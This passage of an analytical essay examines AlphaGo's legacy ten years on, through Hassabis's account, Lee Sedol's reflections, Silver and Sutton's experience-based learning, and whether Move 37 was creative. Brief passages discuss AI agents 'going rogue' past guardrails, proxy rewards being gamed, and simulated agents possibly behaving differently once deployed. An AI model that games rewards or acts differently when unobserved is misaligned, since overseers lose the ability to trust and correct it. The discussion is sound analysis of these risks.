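Hassabis does not discuss the risks of AI in the anniversary essay, though he has often done so elsewhere. Eadicicco and Stewart's *Google's DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*, a CNN article from June 2025, reported that his two main concerns were that AI could fall into the wrong hands and that developers lacked the guardrails to keep autonomous systems under control.

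He repeated both to Abram in April 2026. He described the second as AI "going rogue", and thought it might become a problem within two to four years, as AI agents learned to complete whole tasks on their own. He said developers would have to specify the agents' goals clearly and ensure that the agents could not get around their guardrails, even by accident. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) featured these remarks in a 15-minute video in August, so they can look more recent than they are.

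In July Hassabis wrote in a second essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology, and proposed a US standards body to test the most advanced models. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, the models would have to pass the tests before being sold in the United States. If the danger were serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had spent months building support for the plan. In October he told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents were "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

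This omission affects the anniversary essay's argument. The AGI Hassabis describes would understand the world, plan ahead and use tools, which makes it the kind of autonomous agent he worries about losing control of.

### The anniversary in South Korea

Hassabis repeated this account in Seoul in late April. On 27 April DeepMind and South Korea's science ministry announced a partnership, described in Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026). Google will set up an "AI Campus" in its Seoul offices, where Korean researchers can work with Google's staff and use its scientific models. These include AlphaEvolve and AlphaFold, which more than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use. DeepMind will also work with the Korean AI Safety Institute on research and best practices. The announcement begins with the 2016 match and closes with a section on "the AlphaGo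 legacy".

Two days later Hassabis appeared with Lee at Google's annual Korean event. He called Seoul the place where the modern era of AI began and said the technologies Google had pioneered through AlphaGo were now paving the way to AGI, The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. He also said that creativity like that of Move 37 could bring a new "renaissance" in science, and that AI could perhaps help "solve all diseases in the next 10 to 20 years", according to The Korea Times. Lee spoke more about how the match had changed him.

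The visit also helped Google's business. The head of Google Korea told the same audience that Gemini use was growing faster in Korea than anywhere else in the Asia-Pacific region. Google had met companies including Hyundai and LG over breakfast that day.

### DeepMind's interest in this history

If the modern era of AI began with AlphaGo, it began at Google, more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis has claimed credit for Google more directly elsewhere. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he names transformers and AlphaGo among the published innovations "that the modern industry is built on". An article on Readit reports his estimate that Google's research groups and DeepMind produced about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI.

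A reputation for starting the field helps a company win customers, recruits and government partners, and Google had reason to want that help in 2026. By August, a Gemini update planned for June had still not appeared and several prominent executives had left DeepMind, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

None of this shows that the account is wrong. The people who built these systems are well placed to know where the ideas came from, and outsiders can check much of what Hassabis says about AlphaGo and AlphaZero against DeepMind's papers. He also volunteers unflattering points, such as how far the company's systems are from inventing a game like Go. His claim about Gemini is harder to check because he does not identify the techniques it shares with AlphaGo.

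He was also less definite when speaking at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), where he called AlphaGo "maybe the start of the modern AI era"; the essay has no "maybe". In its publicity, DeepMind has since distinguished more sharply between the AlphaGo years and its current work on Gemini. The description of a November 2026 podcast episode, listed on Moon FM (2026), refers to AlphaGo and AlphaFold as "specialized breakthroughs" that came before that work.

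## Lee Sedol's view: AlphaGo was an early look at what was coming

Lee's two-sentence anniversary statement appears in Hassabis's essay. Lee signs it as an adjunct professor at UNIST, the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology. He writes that AlphaGo's greatest lesson was that the AI era was "a reality arriving on our doorstep", and calls the program a "roadmap from the future" that signalled how the world was about to change.

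Lee claims that people who paid attention to the match had early notice of what AI would do. He does not mention Move 37, AGI or anything DeepMind built later. His claim could be true even if Hassabis were wrong about AlphaGo's influence and AlphaFold and Gemini had taken nothing from it.

"Roadmap" is harder to defend than "preview", because a roadmap shows the route, and nothing in AlphaGo's games suggested that the next great change would come from programs that predict text. *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수* (연, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Financial News, reports that Lee said in August 2026 he had been sure AI would affect people's lives enormously but had not known it would take this form. He also said language models had changed more than he expected.

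### Why he stopped playing

On 19 November 2019 Lee submitted his resignation to the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees professional Go in South Korea. He was 36 and had been a professional for 24 years. Headlines around the world blamed AI, with good reason. Lee told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", according to CNN (2019).

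He also had reasons for retiring that did not involve AI. In March 2019, after losing to the Chinese player Ke Jie, he said it might be his last year. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* quotes his explanation at the time that young players were getting harder to beat and he felt exhausted.

Lee had also been arguing with Go's officials about money for years. In 2016 he announced that he was leaving the players' association because he thought its 15% cut of members' earnings was unfair, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *S. Korean Go grandmaster seeks split with pro body*. By 2019 he was suing the Korea Baduk Association over membership fees, and Gizmodo reported that he gave the dispute as one reason for his decision to retire. Robitzki adds in *Human Go Champion Who Lost to AI Says Machines Cannot Be Defeated* that Lee's nationality kept him out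 of the Chinese and Japanese leagues. Nationality can't have been the only obstacle, since Lee had played for a Chinese team, Guizhou, between 2007 and 2009.

Many Go players doubted the AI explanation for Lee's retirement. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol retires from the KBA*, started by Charlie, a strong amateur pointed out that about 50 people were rated above Lee, which is normal for a 36-year-old in a game where most of the best players are in their early twenties or younger. The same contributor reported that Kim Seungjun, a 9-dan professional, ranked the association dispute as the first reason and AI as the second. That report is second-hand, and another contributor who had watched a Korean interview with Lee thought AI was a strong reason.

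Lee's later explanation makes the ratings matter less. He told 연 that he had wanted to advance the technique of Go, show other players a way forward and inspire people. Once he had to study and follow AI's moves, he could no longer see the point of his work. He might still have had that ambition if fifty humans had been stronger than him, because an original player can change how others play without being the best. But Lee gave this account almost seven years after he resigned, and he did not mention the fatigue or the lawsuit.

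### From a work of art to an answer sheet

Lee gave his clearest account of what he had lost in an interview with Google Korea on 19 March 2024, summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. He had learned Go as an art in which two people think alone and then meet to create a single masterpiece. AlphaGo was not a partner in that sense. It had none of the rhythm of a human opponent, and he compared playing it to hitting a tennis ball against a wall. He said learning Go from AI felt like looking at an answer sheet, which had its good side but also much that he regretted. He would still learn Go if he were born again, he said, but might not turn professional, and he joked that making AI could be fine too.

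Lee's post for Google's blog the same year was more cheerful. He wrote that AlphaGo had to be "creative, not just calculative", and that students could now learn far more by studying games AI had played. He was optimistic about AI as long as people set clear principles for it.

By July his tone was much darker. In *Defeated by artificial intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns*, a New York Times interview by Wakabayashi and Jin (2024), he said that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing". He could no longer enjoy the game, so he retired. He worried more about what people value. He said people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but much of that awe had disappeared since AI came.

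The audience probably explains some of the difference, since Google published the cheerful version. But Lee also voiced his regret about the answer sheet to Google, so it doesn't explain all of it. He seems to have believed both that AI is excellent for teaching Go and that it took away what he most valued in the game.

According to The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee writes in his memoir, *Counting the Stones of Life*, that each player once looked for the best path in an abstract field, but that after AlphaGo, Go became "a game with a predetermined answer". He asks what a professional is for in such a game, when even e-sports players do more than copy a computer. Lee grants that AlphaGo found moves that convention had kept people from considering, but he thinks its overall effect on Go has been bad.

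Go always had a predetermined answer, since every position has a best possible result whether or not anybody knows it. Programs haven't found that answer. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any human, yet AlphaZero beat it. Lee's objection makes more sense as a complaint about authority. Before 2016, when a top professional tried a new opening move, other players might argue about it for years. Now an amateur with a good computer can, in seconds, get a better evaluation of such a move than the professional's.

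Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer, and some of them like it. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* contrasts Lee with Garry Kasparov, who said AI had not hurt chess, and with Magnus Carlsen, who called AlphaZero his hero. So a champion can lose to machines and still be interested in the game. Lee may have found it harder because he wanted to make discoveries as well as win. He also had very little time to adjust. Chess programs took decades to overtake the champions, while Lee went from expecting an easy victory to losing the match within weeks.

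Lee takes no consolation from his one win, which fans made a symbol of human creativity. In 2019 he attributed it to a bug. In the memoir he says he won by choosing a move he would not have played against a human, to make the computer miscalculate. He felt he had cheated, so he played the last game without trying to trick the computer.

### The anniversary year

In 2026, Lee spoke more about working with AI. On 9 March, ten years to the day after the first game, he returned to the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where he had played the match, for an event hosted by the AI startup Enhans. Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that Lee asked the company's AI agent in ordinary language to create a Go program, and it finished in about 20 minutes. After exchanging several moves with the program, he said it felt stronger than AlphaGo and that no human seemed likely to beat it. He told the audience that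 people had competed against AI ten years earlier and were now "entering an era of collaboration".

Several moves at a sponsor's event are not a test of a program's strength. Lee could still have been right, because KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human, was already available, and an agent could have built a board and controls around a program like that. Even AlphaGo Zero took far longer than 20 minutes to train. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that anyone can now easily obtain a superhuman opponent than that an agent can train one from nothing.

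On stage with Hassabis at Google's event on 29 April, Lee called the match "an incredible stroke of luck" and a turning point in his life. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) reports him saying that he had been proud of his creative play and that AlphaGo made him realise how limited his perspective was. In 2024 he had described the defeat as a collapse.

A week later, on 6 May, Lee Sedol appeared at UNIST with Lee Changho, an older champion. The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* reports that Lee Sedol cared less about how strong AI was than about whether a person could look at its answer and form new questions. He also said that creative moves come from countless failures, even though they seem to come from nowhere. Lee Changho added that seeing an answer is different from understanding the path that leads to it.

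On 16 July, Lee Sedol told business leaders on Jeju that AlphaGo Master had amazed him in 2017, but that when AlphaGo Zero appeared later that year he could not even be amazed, because he no longer understood the purpose of its moves. He suspected that people in other industries were also using AI without understanding it (Jo, 2026, *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*). A Go player who copies a move without understanding it soon gets into trouble, because they will not know how to answer an unexpected reply.

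Lee's main prediction at Jeju was a "gap society". People who use AI as an agent that does work for them would pull ahead of those who only ask it questions, until the gap was as wide as that between people who can and can't read. He based this on Go, where he had expected AI to make players more equal but says it did the opposite.

Even if he is right about Go, the comparison with work is weak. Go professionals train with AI but must play without it, so their results depend on how much they have understood and can remember. An office worker can use AI all day, so even a weak writer can hand in a report that AI has improved. AI might still widen the gaps between workers, but Go is not good evidence that it will.

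Lee sounded more hopeful about Go itself on 9 September, at a conference run by Financial News and the science ministry. He said that a player who understood three out of ten of AI's moves could be among the best, and that after years of study professionals had "started playing human Go again". In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 장 (2026) also quotes him describing the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo, widely considered the best player today, as "heaven and earth". Lee would need a handicap to play him. His optimism about Go is a change from the memoir, where he complains that the game is now mostly about how closely a player studies AI. If the later view is correct, copying AI was a stage players had to go through, and the art Lee missed may be coming back in another form.

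### What he thinks people should do

Lee told the September audience that if he could speak to himself before the match, he would tell himself to prepare. He thinks he knew far too little about AI then, but he would still accept the invitation because he considers it an honour to have been AlphaGo's first opponent of that kind.

He applies the same lesson to jobs. In the August interview he said with a laugh that he was, in a way, the first person to lose his job in the AI era, and that more companies had stopped hiring new staff. Even so, he encouraged people to try new things, as he had by writing, lecturing and designing board games, though he admitted that he was still looking for his main occupation.

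Lee was not replaced in the usual sense, though. He resigned, and professional Go continued. His older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, was still playing professionally in 2024 and training with AI. People watch Go to see other people compete, so a stronger program doesn't take a player's place, but a company that needs its accounts done may not care whether a person or a program does them. Lee's career is therefore weak evidence of how many jobs AI will eliminate, and better evidence that people can stop seeing the point of a job they are still allowed to do.

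His views on policy are in tension. In March 2024 he told Google Korea that the most important thing was to control the speed of AI development. That September he argued that excessive fear and regulation were holding the technology back and that South Korea should relax its restrictions, according to UNIST's *Lee Se-dol’s AlphaGo Match Reminiscences*. The two positions could be compatible if he wants a few firm rules and no others, but he has not explained who would control the speed, or how.

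At Jeju, Lee named conviction, philosophy and narrative as "things only humans have". This is a risky claim from someone who went into the match thinking a program could not yet rival his judgement, and who later credited that program with creativity. Language models can already write a story or argue for a philosophy. His point works better as advice than as a prediction about machines, because people will still have to decide what they want and whether a plan is worth carrying out, however good AI's plans become.

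Lee's advice is most concrete when he talks about games. UNIST reported that he told a press conference in April 2025 that the times called for "people who can create board games like Go" rather than people who are good at playing it. He had begun teaching a course that year called "Board Game Development for Scientists". Few students are likely to produce another Go, but designing any game makes them choose its goal and rules, which a Go player never has to do.

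Hassabis uses almost the same task as his test of true invention in an AGI. Both men rank inventing a game above playing one. Lee recommends inventing games to people because machines now play better than they do, while Hassabis wants machines to learn to invent them too. If DeepMind builds a system that can, Lee's students will have to compete with a machine at their own work, as he did in 2016.

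## Researchers who draw a different lesson from AlphaGo

Hassabis and Lee both see AlphaGo as a beginning. Other researchers accept most of the same facts but disagree about why the program succeeded, and therefore about what AI developers should learn from it.

### Learning from experience

David Silver was the first author of DeepMind's AlphaGo paper. Richard Sutton, one of his mentors, shared a Turing Award for early work on reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes three periods of AI. In the "era of simulation", programs such as AlphaZero mastered games and other tasks with a clear reward. In the "era of human data", language models learned from text and people's ratings, and could do a much wider range of tasks. Silver and Sutton thought a third period was about to begin, in which agents would learn mostly from the results of their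 own actions.

They give two reasons for thinking that human data will not be enough. The first is that developers have used most of the high-quality text, or soon will. This is the weaker reason, because better methods may get more out of the same text. The second is that new theorems and technologies lie outside what people have already written, so a model can't find them by imitation alone.

Human ratings have a similar limit. A rater who judges an answer before anyone has acted on it rewards what already looks good to an expert, so the model cannot learn a strategy that experts underrate. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert can read a cake recipe and guess how the cake will taste, or somebody can bake the cake, eat it and report back. They call a reward based on eating the cake "grounded" because it measures a consequence of following the recipe.

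Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, applies the argument to Move 37. If the commentators had rated AlphaGo's moves one by one, they might have trained it never to play that move. But AlphaGo began by imitating human games and still went beyond them.

The essay allows for this, since it criticizes only imitation "in isolation". Its best recent example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

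Most goals have no equivalent of a proof checker, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way to build rewards for them. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a reward, which the agent would learn to increase. If the user was unhappy with the results, the network would adjust how it combined these measures.

Winning is the goal in Go, but exam results are only a proxy for knowing Spanish, and a tutor that maximised them might just drill its pupils on old papers. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward, though they admit that this offers no guarantee. Relying on these corrections also makes the agent depend on human judgement again. They could reply that people would now be judging outcomes instead of guessing at them. But some outcomes take a long time to judge. A patient, for example, may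 not know for ten years whether a health plan worked.

### Two new companies

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue the idea full-time. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. The round was Europe's largest ever seed investment, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). By September, six "cofounders" had joined, four of them former DeepMind colleagues.

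The company goes further than the essay. In Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, it describes its goal as a "superlearner" that can keep discovering knowledge and skills "without relying on human data". In effect, Silver wants to extend AlphaGo Zero's approach from Go to knowledge in general.

He explained why in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He said human data is "like a kind of fossil fuel" that has given AI a shortcut, while a system that learns for itself has a fuel that never runs out. He thinks a language model released in a world where everyone believed the Earth was flat would keep reproducing that belief unless it could learn otherwise by interacting with the world.

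The example is less clear-cut than it sounds. Aristotle argued that the Earth was round partly because it casts a curved shadow on the Moon during lunar eclipses, which people had seen and could record. A model that reasoned well about those records might reach the same conclusion without running its own experiment. It would be unable to do so only if nobody had yet made the observations it needed.

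Starting without human data is also much harder outside Go. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because one of two random players still wins. A program that types at random from 26 letters and a space has about one chance in 200 trillion of producing a particular ten-character answer. It would almost never earn a reward to learn from, which was MuZero's problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ineffable will need tasks that start easy enough for a beginner to succeed by luck and then get harder.

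Silver told WIRED that he would place agents inside simulations, where they could learn to achieve goals and work together, but he would not say much about the simulations. Sutton has reason to doubt this plan. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. They have founded a company, Oak Lab. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, it aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, which is roughly the power a human brain uses.

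Simulations also weaken one of the essay's arguments about safety. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that didn't think in human terms could be harder to understand. They take some comfort from the fact that real-world tests such as drug trials take years, however capable the AI, which could slow AI that improves itself. An agent that trains in a simulation doesn't have to wait for those tests. Silver's answer is that developers can watch how simulated agents treat others, including less intelligent ones. That would be useful, but an agent might behave differently outside the simulation.

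The strongest evidence against Silver and Sutton's view would be a model that learned almost entirely by imitating human text and still regularly made discoveries that experts confirmed. Today's reasoning models can't settle the question, because developers train them on both text and rewards. They count more against Ineffable's plan to use no human data at all. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a new way to multiply matrices using Gemini, which learned from human text.

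### Go as a favourable case

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, writes that despite Go's "mythic air", from a technical point of view "the only problem with Go is scale". The rules are exact and the only reward comes at the end of the game, so DeepMind's task was to make the search manageable.

AlphaGo did this mostly with parts that already existed. Convolutional networks, which it used to read the board, had recently proved effective at recognising images. The self-play training used a basic algorithm called REINFORCE. Go programs had used the same kind of tree search since the 2000s. The new step was putting the learned networks into the search, on a very large scale and with a lot of careful engineering. Dean says she basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

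The game of Go made every stage of AlphaGo's development easier. Training the value network took 30 million games, which computers could play quickly and safely. A chemist running one experiment a day would need about 82,000 years to run 30 million.

Exact rules also let AlphaGo look many moves ahead without making errors about the board position. A program that instead has to predict the results of its actions makes mistakes, and they accumulate. If it predicted each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of 100 steps right only about 37% of the time. Hassabis says the benefit of Move 37 appeared about a hundred moves later.

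Dean lists DeepMind's results outside games. Systems based on MuZero were about 4% better at controlling video compression on YouTube and at allocating memory on chips. More specialised systems brought gains of 5% to 30% in areas including chip layout, matrix multiplication and sorting. Small percentages can be worth a lot to a company of Google's size, but these gains are far smaller than the jump from amateur strength to beating Lee Sedol. The list also includes AlphaProof, whose results at the mathematical olympiad were more dramatic. In all of these areas a computer can measure how good an answer is, so the results are a poor guide to how well the same methods would work where it can't.

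In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and on open-ended ones, such as deciding which program a company should write. They are writing about current AI's effect on society, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace there. But such a gap is what one would expect if reinforcement learning works best when results are easy to check. Part of the gap could come from measurement, since progress is harder to see on a task that has no agreed score.

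Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They write that agents in the simulation era never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended real-world ones. Unlike the sceptics, they think agents now can, because agents can use computers as people do and receive rewards based on what happens in the world.

AlphaProof gives them some support. Mathematics is open-ended, but people made part of it checkable by building formal languages for proofs, and they could do the same for other subjects. However, the check shows only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving.

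The argument from Go's closed rules would be much weaker if training on checkable tasks made models much better at uncheckable ones. If a model trained on proofs and programs also became a better teacher or negotiator, judged by how its pupils did and how its deals turned out, developers would need only enough checkable tasks to train on, even though most of life is unlike Go.

### Text training and general ability

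A general system has to know about many subjects, and AlphaGo's training taught it only about Go. Language models got their breadth from text. Kahn explains that developers use some reinforcement learning only afterwards, often with people rating answers thumbs up or thumbs down. On this view, developers added AlphaGo's methods to systems that were already general.

Some of the best evidence for this history comes from Silver and Sutton, who dislike where it led. They say that training on human data produced agents so much more versatile than the game-playing programs that researchers largely abandoned learning from experience. They think the field lost something valuable as a result, the ability of a program to discover knowledge for itself. Hassabis similarly conceded to Abram that transformers with some reinforcement learning on top had turned out to be enough for language.

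Even the reinforcement learning that turned language models into chatbots had little in common with AlphaGo's. It involved no opponent and no winner. Silver and Sutton write that human experts estimated value, as a network had done in AlphaGo, and that models had less need to explore because they had already learned so much from people. Rewards more like AlphaGo's became important later, when developers used reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming.

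Text training probably made that later stage possible. A model trained on a lot of mathematics will solve some problems at the first attempt, so it has successes to learn from. AlphaGo followed the same order, learning from human games before it played against itself. Language model developers may not have taken the idea from AlphaGo, though, because imitating experts before practising alone is an obvious way to learn.

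The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates the two kinds of program more sharply. She counts language models and systems that play Go or predict protein shapes among the "diverse and unrelated technologies" that people call AI, and argues that the shared name is part of a marketing pitch. "Unrelated" is too strong, since AlphaGo and language models both use deep neural networks and combine imitation with reinforcement learning. But she is right that a shared name is no evidence that success at one task will carry over to another.

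Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power end up beating methods built on human knowledge. In Go, one of his examples, researchers spent years trying to give programs a human understanding of the game, but their efforts proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs could search effectively at scale. It is hard to say which side this history favours. Training on text is also a general method that exploits computing power, so its supporters can claim the lesson too, but the text itself is human knowledge. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

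Whether today's systems came "mainly" from text also depends on what is measured. A stage of training could use little computing power and still turn a model that talks fluently about mathematics into one that solves hard problems. The evidence most likely to overturn this view would be a comparison of the same models before and after reinforcement learning, showing that they had few of their most useful abilities beforehand. If Ineffable built a general system without any text, it would prove that text was unnecessary but would not change how Gemini came about.

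### Where the views divide

Several of these views are compatible. Someone could believe that Go was a favourable case and that text gave AI its breadth, and still agree with Lee that the match was an early warning, because Lee's claim does not depend on how later systems work. Silver and Hassabis disagree most clearly. Hassabis wants to add AlphaGo's search and planning to Gemini, while Silver wants to start again without the human data that Gemini learned from.

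| Lesson of AlphaGo | Main source | Factual question it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its methods began a path to AGI | Hassabis | How much of AlphaGo's design do AlphaFold, Gemini and other later systems use? |
| It gave early notice of the AI era | Lee | Did other fields go on to change as Go did? |
| AI should learn from the results of its own actions | Silver and Sutton | Can systems discover more by relying less on human data? |
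| Go was a favourable case | Dean on Go, Kapoor and colleagues on current AI | Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones? |
| Text mattered more than games | The history in Silver and Sutton | Which abilities do language models have before reinforcement learning? |

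## Was Move 37 creative?

Hassabis's history of modern AI starts from a "creative spark", so it depends largely on whether Move 37 was creative. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who spent decades studying creativity and computers, defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. The move was certainly surprising, which leaves the questions of whether it was new and how good it was. A move could be new and good by luck, so how AlphaGo found it also matters.

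### How new the move was

Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 was the probability that AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, assigned to Move 37. The position had almost certainly never come up before, so the figure was an extrapolation from similar-looking positions, not a count of how often people had played the move there.

About 325 points were still empty, so a player choosing at random would have been about 30 times more likely to play Move 37 than the network estimated. But most of the other empty points were poor places to play and must have had tiny probabilities too. If 300 moves each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, their combined probability would be 3%, and people would play one of them about once in 33 turns.

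Go programs that learned from self-play give the move a much higher probability. In *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's main developer reports that a recent version of its network assigns the move a probability of about 25% before any search, 2,500 times Google's figure. The move was improbable only by the standards of the human games AlphaGo was trained on.

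Even so, those standards were widely shared. In a WIRED report that the blogger rfmcdonald quotes, Fan Hui said he had "never seen a human play this move". Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming there had been a mistake. A post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* mentions comments that the move had made the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals laugh.

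The shoulder hit was already a standard technique. According to the same WIRED report, quoted by Snell (2016) in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, the move might have made sense in another situation. People were surprised to see it in that place at that time. Fan Hui's memory is good evidence that professionals rarely or never played this way, but a search of their game records for early shoulder hits on the fifth line would be a better test. It is safer to say that AlphaGo used a familiar technique where experts had learned not to use it than to say that it invented a new one.

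### How good the move was

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis using KataGo, found that KataGo would have played another exchange of moves before choosing the same move as AlphaGo. KataGo's developer adds that the program's evaluation hardly changes over Move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about equally good. So Move 37 was good, but probably not the only good move.

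This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's claim that Move 37 was decisive. If AlphaGo would have stood about as well after a different move, Move 37 can't have decided the game. Lee's account doesn't suggest a turning point there either, since he said he had never felt ahead.

Hassabis could still be right that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. According to Go Magic, it connected distant parts of the board and supported several weak groups. But useful stones are easy to pick out once the game is over, and a different move might have proved useful somewhere else. A fair test would have strong programs play on from the position many times, with and without Move 37, and compare how often Black won. KataGo's evaluations, which estimate that result, suggest little difference.

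AlphaGo did not foresee the hundred moves that followed Move 37. KataGo's developer says the likely replies are fairly simple. The hard part is judging whether the resulting arrangement of stones will help over the next 50 to 100 moves, which is too far ahead for people or programs to calculate. AlphaGo relied mainly on its value network to make this judgment.

Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the move must have had a very high evaluation to overcome its low probability. But its evaluation may have needed to be only slightly higher than those of the alternatives. If the search had visited two moves 50,000 times each, one with a starting probability of 0.30 and the other of 0.0001, the less probable move would have needed an average evaluation only about 0.01 higher to stay ahead under DeepMind's published selection rule, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is consistent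 with KataGo's analysis, which rated other moves about as good. Bailey also notes that AlphaGo's search involved some randomness. With several moves so close in value, the same program might have played a different one if run again.

### Move 78 and the correct reply

Google's estimate for Lee's Move 78 was just as low. One player in the 2016 forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* pointed out that AlphaGo's search would therefore have spent little time on the move before Lee played it.

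AlphaGo answered Move 78 on the centre point of the board. Another player in the discussion thread apetresc opened argued that the point directly next to Lee's stone was stronger. Gu Li reportedly called Move 78 divine, but an early post in the same thread reported that two other professionals, Myungwan Kim and Haylee, couldn't make it work against correct replies. Analysis by modern programs supports them. Go Magic says Black was still winning comfortably after Move 78, so correct play would have refuted it.

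Move 37 was therefore sound but changed little. Move 78 turned the game around even though it was unsound. Lee was far enough behind to lose if both sides played well from there, so he needed a move that AlphaGo would answer badly. KataGo's developer says that sharp tactical fights are still the weakest part of the best programs' play, and that professionals can occasionally calculate better than the programs.

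Move 37 has a better claim to being creative than Move 78 if a creative move has to be objectively good, but a weaker one if it has to work against the actual opponent.

### What kind of creativity

Boden described three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a poet compares two things nobody had thought to compare. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style or set of rules and finds possibilities that others have missed. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

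You On AI Field Guide's *Move 37* reports that the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy classes the move as exploratory, and that he distinguishes it from a surprising glitch because AlphaGo chose it based on its own evaluation. The exploratory label seems right, since AlphaGo didn't change the rules or aim of Go. The best argument for calling the move transformational is that professionals' distrust of the fifth line was a kind of rule, and AlphaGo broke it. But AlphaGo had never followed that rule, because its policy network had only rated such moves as unlikely. Human players had to change their rules, and one professional quoted by Google DeepMind (2017) said that AlphaGo's play "makes us feel more free".

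Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Move 37 was a discovery for AlphaGo, because its search selected the move over those favored by a network trained on human games. KataGo's network, however, ranks the same move among its top candidates.

#### Search as a creative process

A student who has learned the conventions of Go from her teachers might consider a move they would have rejected, judge from long experience that it will work, and play it against a champion. Most people would call that creative. AlphaGo did much the same, with its value network in place of her experience. KataGo's developer thinks such moves differ from human ones only in degree, since top professionals also find moves by intuition that strong amateurs would never consider.

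The case against calling Move 37 creative is that AlphaGo was only optimising. Its designers chose the goal and wrote the procedure for pursuing it. The program had no preference for original moves and no way of recognising that this one was original. It chose the move by the same steps as its most routine replies.

Most of this applies to people as well. Lee was trying to win too, and he used the same brain for routine moves as for brilliant ones. Nobody would conclude from a complete description of how his neurons worked that he wasn't creative. The stronger objection is that AlphaGo couldn't explain the idea afterwards, use it outside Go or decide that some other problem was more interesting. Hassabis's test of inventing a game as good as Go is aimed at this wider ability. These limits are a good reason not to call AlphaGo a creative mind, but they don't make the move less original.

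#### Lee's judgement

In a statement on Google DeepMind's website, Lee says he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, but decided it was creative when he saw Move 37. Few people were better able to judge whether a Go move was original. His remark is weaker evidence about how AlphaGo worked, because the program did calculate probabilities. If the move was creative, then calculating probabilities can produce creative moves.

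A contributor to the LessWrong discussion suspects that people changed what they meant by "creative". Before the match, many said that computers couldn't master Go because they lacked intuition or creativity. When AlphaGo won, people were tempted to say that it must have had these qualities. Boden's definition is useful here because she published it in 1990, long before AlphaGo's win could have influenced it. Move 37 meets her definition as an exploratory idea that was about as good as the alternatives.

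### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A single surprising move could be a fluke. A program would be more impressive if it had ideas that worked in many positions and that experts could learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), including Hassabis, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's chess. The paper gives Move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had, but its experiments did not involve Go.

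When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces thousands of intermediate numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, which they wrote as a list of weights, v. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rated worse, and looked for weights such that, at every step,

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

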